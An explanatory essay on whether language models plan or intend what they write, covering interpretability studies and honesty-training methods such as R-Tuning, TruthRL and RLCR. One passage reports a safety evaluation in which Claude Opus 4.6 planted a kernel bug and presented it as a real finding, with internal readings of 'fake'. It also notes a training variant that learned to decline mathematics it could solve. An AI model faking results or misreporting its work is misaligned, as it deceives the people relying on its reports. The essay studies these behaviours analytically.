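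## Whether writing one word at a time rules out plans and intentions

A model could lack any internal marker of truth and still have an aim when it writes. The view that generation is externally driven combines three claims, which are that the prompt starts the output, that chance determines which words are chosen, and that no internal aim guides the writing. Each could be true without the others, and only the third would distinguish a model from a human speaker in the way the view requires.

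### The prompt and the random draw

A prompt starts a chatbot's answer, just as a question starts a person's. Bob told Alice about Burundi because she asked. He could also have raised the subject himself, which a simple chatbot can't do, but an unprompted remark is no more likely to be true than a reply.

Chance does affect which words come out, but models hallucinate without it, since obscure birthdays still come out wrong under greedy decoding.

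Random sampling adds errors when the model's most probable answer is right and removes some when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and a wrong one 40 percent. Greedy decoding will always be right, while sampling at a temperature of 1 will be wrong 40 percent of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, greedy decoding will always be wrong and sampling will be right 40 percent of the time.

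That leaves the claim about aims, which researchers can test by looking for a plan inside a model and changing it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. They took the most probable token at each step, and Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, which could have produced the same lines. It would have written a sensible line about hunger and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

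The researchers then altered the plan. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it". Steering Haiku towards a different word worked only at the line break, where the planning features were active.

The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted the comparison that begins with "like", and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. For example, Haiku originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's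 verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to the new word.

A program can write one token at a time while the model's internal activity already represents possible tokens several positions ahead. Next-token training may encourage this. Poets choose the words in the middle of a line to set up the rhyme at its end, so a model that anticipates the rhyme should predict those words better.

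The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. Writing a rhyming line is also a short task with an obvious reason to plan, so the experiment doesn't show that Haiku plans whole answers in the same way.

### Words the model has not written

A newer method has revealed such plans in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drawing on global workspace theory. Neuroscientists developed this theory to explain why people can report and reason with only a little of what their brains process. According to the theory, most processing happens in separate specialised systems, and a small amount of content enters a shared workspace that many of them can use.

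To look for something comparable in a model, Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's activity at a middle layer would tend to make it write, either immediately or later:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

- h is the list of activations at the middle layer.
- h′ is the list at the final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The derivative ∂h′/∂h measures how a small change in h would alter it.
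- J averages that effect over positions in 1,000 prompts, which separates what the activity generally makes the model write from what it does in one context.
- W is the model's own matrix for turning final activations into a score for each token. The norm step rescales the activations first, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens ranked "fight" highly, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the activity for "fight" with that for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

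The same method works on facts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 outputs "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 similar questions, this kind of replacement made the corresponding new answer the most probable one in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

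For a typical concept, the activity that the lens picks out made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the model's representation. But when the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category and then swapped only this part for another item's, the new item entered the model's five most probable answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they swapped everything else.

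Much of the model's writing doesn't depend on this workspace. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

The researchers also suppressed the ten most active workspace words at each position, except any the model was about to write. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed, but scores on open trivia questions fell below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on questions that required an unstated step fell almost to zero when the suppression covered the most layers. In ordinary text the model stayed fluent, but it sometimes gave a generic continuation where the context required a specific one.

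This partly supports the externally driven view. A model can produce fluent, plausible text while the activity it uses for flexible reasoning is suppressed, and many hallucinations look like plausible text that ignores the particulars. But the researchers suppressed that activity artificially, so their experiment doesn't establish that a model invents a birthday because its workspace is inactive.

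The lens also doesn't show what a model is asserting. It lists single tokens without indicating how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might be part of a true claim, a false one or a question. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Most of the evidence for planning described here comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company invited comments from two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing during their discussions, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

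### "Did you mean to say that?"

People can often distinguish a word they meant to say from a slip of the tongue. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can do something similar. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, the models typically called it an accident.

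A model could give that answer without any memory of an intention, by rereading the conversation and detecting that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. To rule this out, Lindsey repeated the test while adding the activity pattern for "bread" before the forced word. The visible conversation was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intentional.

He tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The models called the word an accident less often when he added the matching pattern than when he added nothing or the pattern for a random word. Adding the matching pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. The reduction was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Lindsey concludes that these models rely partly on activity from before a word appeared to judge whether they meant it.

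Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing for a communicative intention, but Lindsey uses "intention" to mean the model's earlier prediction of its own next word. Grice's speaker wants her hearer to believe something and to recognise that she wants this, and predicting "bread" doesn't involve such a wish.

The check also compares the word only with the prediction, much as Levelt's speaker checks her words only against her message. If a model had predicted "15 June" and that date appeared in its answer, the date could pass the check as intended and still be the wrong birthday.

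After Opus 4.1 accepted "bread", it made up a reason for having thought of it, much as Johansson and colleagues' participants explained choices they hadn't made. Lindsey produced the published transcripts at a temperature of zero, so the model invented this reason without random sampling. But it did so after an artificial change to its activity, which doesn't happen in ordinary conversations.

Models are also unreliable at reporting their own states. In another experiment, Lindsey told them that he might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. The base models he tried reported a thought no more often when he had injected one than when he hadn't, which suggests that such reports depend heavily on later training.

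### Writing a poem or rating one

A human speaker starts with something to say, and a listener has to work out what it is. A language model uses the same network to process a prompt and to write a reply, so we might expect it to have no equivalent of these two roles.

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, looked for signs of a plan or intention in token probabilities. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. They then fed the same poems back after other prompts. Some prompts were reworded requests to write the poem, while others presented the poem and asked for a rating or an opinion. If only the topic mattered, the probabilities should have changed about equally in both cases.

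They changed more when the prompt asked for a judgment. With four writing prompts and three judging prompts, the average change was 1.8 times as large as when the researchers reworded the request. In four other open models, the ratio ranged from 1.53 to 2.11. The difference was largest at the beginning of a poem and shrank as the poem's words accumulated.

Marklová and colleagues are unsure what a difference of this size means, with good reason. In Llama, the probabilities after writing and judging prompts were still almost perfectly correlated (0.97 to 0.98). Rewording a request could change them by up to 0.024 on average, almost as much as the smallest change from a judging prompt, 0.028.

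A simpler possible explanation is that a poem somebody submits for rating may differ from one a chatbot writes on request, and a good next-token predictor should learn that difference. The experiment shows that a model responds to the role a prompt gives it, but the result would be the same whether or not the model intended to communicate anything.

### Defending an early mistake

The planning experiments show later words influencing earlier ones. An early word can also determine what follows, which can produce hallucinations. Suppose a model is asked whether 97 is prime and begins with "No". It then has to justify that mistake, and may claim that 97 is 7 × 13, even though it would answer 91 if asked for that product.

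Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When tested on their own false claims, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this "hallucination snowballing", because the models commit to an early error and then make others they would otherwise have avoided.

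This is some of the best evidence for the externally driven view. The model can identify the claim as false, but the preceding text still leads it to write the claim. Simhi and colleagues found something similar when wrong answers in a prompt led a model to answer incorrectly even though it had the correct fact.

But a model with an aim could also snowball. If it aimed to justify its first word, it would produce the same text, and people also defend answers they have blurted out. Writing one word at a time also doesn't force a model to continue with the mistake. The model can't delete "No", but it can still write "Actually, 97 is prime".

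A control test by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that a newer model often corrects itself. They started Sonnet 4.5's reply with an error, such as the wrong capital city or a choice that obviously contradicted the interests of the person described. The model argued for the error only 3 percent of the time. In nearly every other case, it corrected the error or ended its turn.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the researchers supplied the mistakes and chose obvious ones. A model may be less likely to correct an error it made itself on a difficult question. Still, the result counts against the idea that next-token generation forces a model to defend whatever it has already written.

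When Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 choose against its own stated preference, for instance between animal welfare and cheap food, it argued for the forced choice 88 percent of the time. Right after that choice, the lens showed the word "BUT" far more strongly than in the control tests, though the model almost never stated an objection. So a model may continue in line with what it has already written even when its internal activity seems to conflict with it.

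### A plan to say something false

Planning a sentence does not require any concern for whether it is true. A model might select "15 June" before it writes "Adam Kalai was born on" and choose every word to lead up to that date, without any evidence for it. The sentence would be a hallucination even though the model planned it. Planning can even make a false answer more convincing, because the rest of the sentence will fit the error.

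In one case, a model's internal activity suggests that it was planning a deception. During a safety evaluation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. The model failed to find one, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course and "fake" when it wrote that it would "add" the bug. The model's text had not yet mentioned deception.

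A user who received the false bug report would call it a hallucination, but its cause differs from that of an invented birthday. The model seems to have represented the bug as fake while presenting it as real, which in Frankfurt's terms makes the report look more like a lie than like bullshit. The lens can't confirm that reading, because it shows the word "fake" but not what the word applies to, and the researchers selected the case as an illustration. If the reading is right, the model produced this falsehood because it had an aim, the opposite of what we would expect under the externally driven view.

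### Beliefs, aims and role-play

Some philosophers think that models' behaviour already justifies crediting them with beliefs and aims. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question through interpretationism, the theory that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does. On this view, if a desire to help the user and certain beliefs about how to do so best explain a chatbot's replies, then the chatbot has that desire and those beliefs.

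In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that everyday descriptions such as "ChatGPT answered my question" are literally true. They reason that answering a question suggests knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention. They reject the objection that a model can't have such states because it is "just" a next-token predictor, arguing that a description of a system's parts doesn't settle what the whole can do. They also don't think hallucinations count against their view, since people with beliefs and intentions make mistakes too.

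The main reply is that the model is playing a part. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a system that produces what a certain character would say. An actor playing Macbeth says he wants the crown, but we don't conclude that the actor wants it. Marklová and colleagues draw on that paper to argue that if a simulated persona has intentions, those intentions are simulated too.

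Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate the difference with a guessing game. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" normally has one in mind and answers questions about it. A chatbot may have no object in mind but still give consistent answers, then name an object that fits them when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

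In the workspace experiments, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it, and replacing that activity with "Rugby" changed the answer. So the model represented its choice internally before stating it. But the researchers took that reading immediately before the answer, so it doesn't show that the model can hold one choice through many questions, as the guessing game requires.

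A model's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what happens inside it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. Its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Internally, it had run two processes at once, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. An interpreter who relied on the explanation would credit Haiku with a method it hadn't used. Cappelen and Dever could answer that people also misdescribe how they think, as the swapped photographs showed, and that Haiku still knew the sum.

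Both sides can accept the rhyming experiments. Goldstein and Lederman could call the planned "rabbit" part of an aim to write a good couplet, and Shanahan could call it part of the machinery for playing a poet. They disagree about what counts as an intention, and settling that wouldn't show which birthdays a model will get wrong.

The role-play account suggests a practical test for some errors. Shanahan and his co-authors distinguish a chatbot that plays someone with a sincere but mistaken belief from one that is making things up. A model with outdated training data should name the same former champion each time a user regenerates its reply, while an invented answer should vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, which fits the pattern for invented answers. The test works only if the program samples words at random, because greedy decoding makes invented answers stable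 too.

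## Whether alignment training is needed, and how training for honesty works

A model can plan a sentence without evidence for what it states. Many researchers conclude that developers must do more after pretraining to make models honest. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, define the alignment problem as a mismatch between how an AI system behaves and what its designers intend or its users expect. They name hallucination as a main concern for language models. An honest model, by the definition they adopt, gives accurate information and signals how confident it is.

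The argument for further training has four steps:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people wrote.
2. Probable text is not always true.
3. More data and larger models do not remove this gap.
4. So developers need a further signal, tied to the truth or to what users want.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first two steps with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The cellist was born in Paris, so a model that nearly always writes "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right. But its cross-entropy would be very high if the training text worded the answer differently. If the model gave the actual wording a probability of one in a million, its loss would be 13.8. A model that spread its probability over many wordings and places, including Antarctica, might give the actual wording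 5 percent and have a loss of only 3.0. Pretraining would favour the second model, although it sometimes names the wrong continent.

The fourth step combines two training signals, one for what users want and one for what is true. Sharoff's argument is about what users want. Because models have no communicative needs of their own, their output can be badly out of place even when it reads as though someone meant it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Sharoff's remedies are preference training (RLHF) and explicit restrictions on what a model may write. Neither requires checking whether the output is true, so his argument supports ordinary alignment training. An argument for honesty training has to show that models need a signal for truth specifically, and that depends mostly on the third step.

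### Do larger models repeat more myths?

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tried was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers' explanation was that larger models imitate human text better, including its popular myths. They concluded that training models to do something other than imitate web text was more promising than making them larger.

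The pattern of larger models being less truthful did not last, which makes the third step less secure. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two base models, Gopher and Chinchilla, trained with about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but had learned from more than four times as much text. On multiple-choice *TruthfulQA* questions with no worked examples in the prompt, Gopher chose the right answer 29.5 percent of the time and Chinchilla 43.6 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues noted the contrast with the 2021 result and suggested that better modelling of the pretraining text could by itself bring large improvements.

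The design of the test may also have made large models look worse. Lin and colleagues wrote more than half of the questions by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 model and dropping most of those it answered correctly, although they found the same trend in other families of models. The questions and answers have since been on the web for years, so newer models may have been trained on them, which makes a high score today weak evidence of truthfulness.

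The third step holds in a weaker form, because more data and larger models reduce errors without removing them. More text can teach a model that common myths also have corrections. It helps less with obscure birthdays, since Kalai and Vempala point out that new text keeps adding facts that appear only once. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee requires an unattainable amount of data. This leaves room for a further training signal, which developers can supply through examples, preferences or rewards.

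### Examples that teach a model to say it is unsure

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blame many hallucinations on ordinary fine-tuning. Developers usually train a model on questions with correct answers, whether or not the model could have answered them. If it has never learned a fact, being trained to state that fact teaches it to produce an answer it has no basis for. Zhang and colleagues' method, R-Tuning, treats these questions differently:

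1. Ask the pretrained model every question in the training set and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Put the questions it gets right in a "certain" group and the others in an "uncertain" group.
3. After each correct answer, add a question asking whether the model is sure. Follow it with "I am sure" for the certain group and "I am unsure" for the uncertain group.
4. Train the model on the result with the usual cross-entropy loss, counting only the answer and the statement of certainty.

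When a user later asks a question, the model answers and then completes a sentence that begins "I am". A program can withhold the answer if the model continues with "unsure".

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on questions that no model should answer, including a set about concepts that do not exist. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B declined to answer 2.0 percent of that set, even though the prompt gave it the option to refuse. It declined 20.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 99.2 percent after R-Tuning.

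A model that refused everything would score 100 percent on those questions, so results on questions with answers also matter. For these, Zhang and colleagues scored each model out of 100 on how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. With LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning scored 68.9 on multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. With LLaMA-7B, it scored 74.6 on factual questions from unfamiliar subject areas, below the 78.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

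A later experiment shows how badly this kind of training can transfer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of R-Tuning that replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if a model had failed a question in all of 256 attempts. Before training on factual questions, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards it solved 2.4 percent and abstained on 91.3 percent. It made fewer errors, but it had apparently learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question rather than to recognise the ones it couldn't answer.

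When a model should abstain also depends on whether it can look things up. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) tries R-Tuning and in-context fine-tuning on models that retrieve documents. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training prompts and trains the model to refuse when its own knowledge and the passages together don't supply the answer.

### Preferences based on checked facts

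Abstention suits a question with one answer. A biography may contain 20 claims, and refusing to write it because three are doubtful would waste the other 17. Tian and colleagues instead trained models to prefer versions with a higher share of correct claims. Human checking would have been expensive, since professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one generated biography, so Tian and colleagues automated it:

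1. Sample several answers to the same request, such as ten short biographies of one person.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. Score the claims. One scorer checks them against Wikipedia. Another turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from the base model Llama 1, and takes the share that fall into the largest group of matching answers.
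4. Compare every pair of answers to the request, and mark the one with the higher average score as preferred.
5. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO adjusts the language model directly, without training a separate preference model first. For each pair, it reduces

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the other. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training discourages large changes. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other.

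Tian and colleagues trained models on biographies of 296 people and tested them on biographies of 59 others, and did the same with questions about medical conditions. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. The starting point is a version they had fine-tuned to write such answers but not yet trained on preferences.

| | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong |
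|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Preferences from Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Preferences from consistency | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Training on the Wikipedia preferences reduced the share of wrong claims in biographies from 30 to about 11 percent and added correct ones. Training on the consistency preferences removed nearly as many errors but also some correct claims.

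The same Wikipedia scorer was used to choose the training pairs and mark the results, so the model might have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people rate some answers from Llama 1. In the human ratings, accuracy on biographies rose from 58 to 85 percent, about the same improvement as in the automatic scores. On medical questions it rose from 66 to 84 percent, a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 27 in the automatic scores. The training did improve accuracy, but the automatic scores overstated the gain on medical questions. The answers also became plainer, and GPT-4 rated 31 of 40 as less conversational than before.

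The consistency scores offer some evidence that models carry unused knowledge signals. Tian and colleagues trained Llama 1 using scores computed from its own answers, without checking claims against a reference work. Wrong claims per biography still fell from 12.16 to 2.94, so the model's answers already contained information about which claims were likely to be wrong. However, a myth that the model repeats in all 20 samples gets a perfect score. On medical questions, Llama 1's wrong claims rose slightly, from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer.

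Training a model on more accurate text can make it hallucinate more. A model given relevant documents writes more accurate biographies than it does unaided. *FLAME* (2024) reports that a model trained to prefer these aided biographies over its unaided ones hallucinated more than before that step. Training on preferences among the model's own unaided biographies, scored for factual accuracy, made it more accurate. The aided biographies likely increased hallucination because they contain details the model never learned, so it learns to write in that much detail without having the documents.

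*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model on questions paired with a requested level of accuracy and an answer that meets it. Users can then raise the required percentage in the prompt to get fewer facts but a higher share of correct ones. The training set covers 500 people or things.

### A reward for abstaining

Examples and preference pairs come from answers collected before the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces new answers as it trains, and a program rewards each one. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It samples a group of answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage:

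advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If a model answers a question wrongly three times and abstains once, a reward of −1 for everything except a right answer gives all four responses the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL, the average reward is −0.75, and the abstention's reward of 0 is above it. If the model is instead right twice, wrong once and abstains once, the average is +0.25, so abstaining scores below average and becomes less probable. An abstention has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which matches the 50 percent confidence threshold in an exam that deducts one point per error.

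The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Wei and colleagues started from a version of the model that already followed instructions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning variant | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
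| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers raised the error rate, as Zhang and colleagues' explanation would predict. TruthRL more than halved it and also increased the share of right answers. Compared with TruthRL, the right-or-wrong reward produced about four more right answers per hundred questions but also 20 more wrong ones. Someone who can easily check each answer might therefore prefer the model trained with that reward, while someone who can't might prefer TruthRL.

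Wei and colleagues also looked at CRAG questions that almost none of the methods answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5 percent of them and was wrong on the rest, while some other methods were wrong nearly every time. On the school mathematics problems, where the R-Tuning variant had declined to answer almost all of them, TruthRL abstained on only 2.7 percent. Its error rate fell from 16.3 to 12.7 percent, and it solved slightly more problems than before.

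The best reward for abstaining depends on how much an answer is worth to the user. When Wei and colleagues raised this reward from 0 to +0.5, the error rate on CRAG fell further, to 15.8 percent, but the share of correct answers fell from 56.6 to 50.5 percent. With a reward of −0.5, the error rate rose to 26.9 percent.

These are small models by current standards, and Wei and colleagues used other language models to grade the answers. The result did not depend much on the grader, since TruthRL's error rate on CRAG was between 18.2 and 20.2 percent with all three they tried.

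### A reward for stating the right confidence

A model that must either answer or abstain can't tell a user that it has a good guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a number with each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to judge probabilities.

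Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. If the model reports 30 percent confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 when the answer is right and −0.3² = −0.09 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. If it overstates its confidence as 90 percent, its reward is 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, which lowers the average to −0.27.

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

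p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of success. That leaves a score of p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A reward for calibration alone would lack that second incentive, because a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence, and score perfectly. Adding a point for a right answer fixes this for some calibration rewards but not all. If RLCR used the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome instead of its squared penalty, an honest answer with a 30 percent chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. RLCR avoids this because its squared penalty can never exceed the 1 point for a right answer.

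Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. An error of 0.37 means confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average.

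| | HotpotQA, right | HotpotQA, calibration error | Six other sets, right | Six other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On other questions, the trained model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Prompting helped much less than changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

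A probe trained to predict from that model's final activations whether its answers were right had a calibration error of 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on the other datasets. The activations gave a usable signal on familiar questions, but training the model to report its confidence generalized better to new ones.

RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. An answer with even a tiny chance of being right earns slightly more than zero reward on average, so training still favors naming a date for Adam Kalai's birthday, with a stated confidence near zero. The model's error rate on HotpotQA was therefore about the same as with the ordinary reward, but RLCR improved how it presented its wrong answers. "15 June, with 1 percent confidence" is false but hardly presented as fact, so it is a mistake but not a hallucination under the definition that requires a confident error. A developer could also lower the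 error rate by hiding every answer below a chosen confidence.

### Does honesty training supply the missing intention?

Honesty training ties a model's output to whether it is true, which pretraining does only indirectly. Some philosophers think that this kind of tie can connect a model's words to the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model can have this connection without a camera or a body. They draw on a theory in which a thing's function is what it was selected for doing. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept its owner's ancestors alive. Similarly, if training preserves certain states in a model because they carry information about the world that makes its answers accurate, those states and answers acquire the function of fitting the world.

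On this theory, a model's function depends on what its training selects. Preference training with human raters selects answers that people approve of, so the resulting function may be to please raters rather than to describe the world accurately. There is a stronger case that TruthRL produces the function of accurate description, because it rewards answers that match known facts. The case is weaker for Tian and colleagues' consistency scores, which reward agreement with the model's other answers without checking them against facts at that stage.

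A critic can object that all of this only shapes behaviour. A reward makes some strings of tokens more probable, and a model could earn it by learning which kinds of question to decline, without representing anything about the world. The R-Tuning variant that abstained on mathematics it could solve is evidence that this happens. Mollo and Millière could reply that natural selection also acts on what animals do, and few people conclude that animals represent nothing. The critic then has to name something that animals have and trained models lack. One candidate is a stake in the outcome, since misjudging a cliff can kill an animal, while a model's errors in training only lead to changes in its parameters.

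Even if Mollo and Millière are right, a function is not a communicative intention. A fuel gauge has the function of matching the level in the tank, but it has no intention to make the driver believe anything. Grice's speaker intends her hearer to believe something and to recognise that intention, and none of the rewards above requires a model to have such an intention. Honesty training can still provide what makes a calculator reliable, which is that someone built or adjusted the system to give correct outputs, and error rates fell in these experiments whether or not the models meant anything by their answers.

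### Fewer errors without retraining

A signal about truth can come from documents that a program retrieves for the model, or from a check on the answer before the user sees it, so it doesn't have to come from training.

Wei and colleagues' results show what retrieval does before any honesty training. The figures below are averages over four sets of factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
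|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no documents | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |

Retrieval clearly helped Qwen. Llama gave more right answers with documents, but it also abstained less, and its error rate rose slightly. Retrieved passages can be irrelevant or wrong, and a model given documents may answer when it should decline. Honesty training with TruthRL mainly removed Llama's wrong answers, reducing its average error rate to 20.5 percent without documents and 18.8 percent with them. Retrieval mainly added right answers, raising them from 31.0 to 44.4 percent.

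Sharoff argues that retrieval can't remove every error. A model is trained on far more text than any set of reference documents contains, so what it learned in training may override the documents. Restricting the model to what the documents explicitly state would prevent this, but it would also stop the model from drawing the ordinary inferences that useful answers often need. Rewording a dense legal text for a general reader also moves the answer further from its source.

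Checking an answer before showing it can work with a model whose developer allows no access to its internals. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026), a program computes three scores between 0 and 1:

- A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- P is how much the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.
- C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

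The gate blocks the answer if 1 − (A + P + C)/3 is above 0.55. Hintsanen tested it on 50 questions, ten of which had an answer in the supplied text. On the other 40, the model should have abstained because the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory. GPT-4o answered when it should have abstained on 30 percent of all 50 questions without the gate and on 18 percent with it. In most of the remaining failures, two sources disagreed, and GPT-4o picked one and repeated it consistently, so the answer looked well supported.

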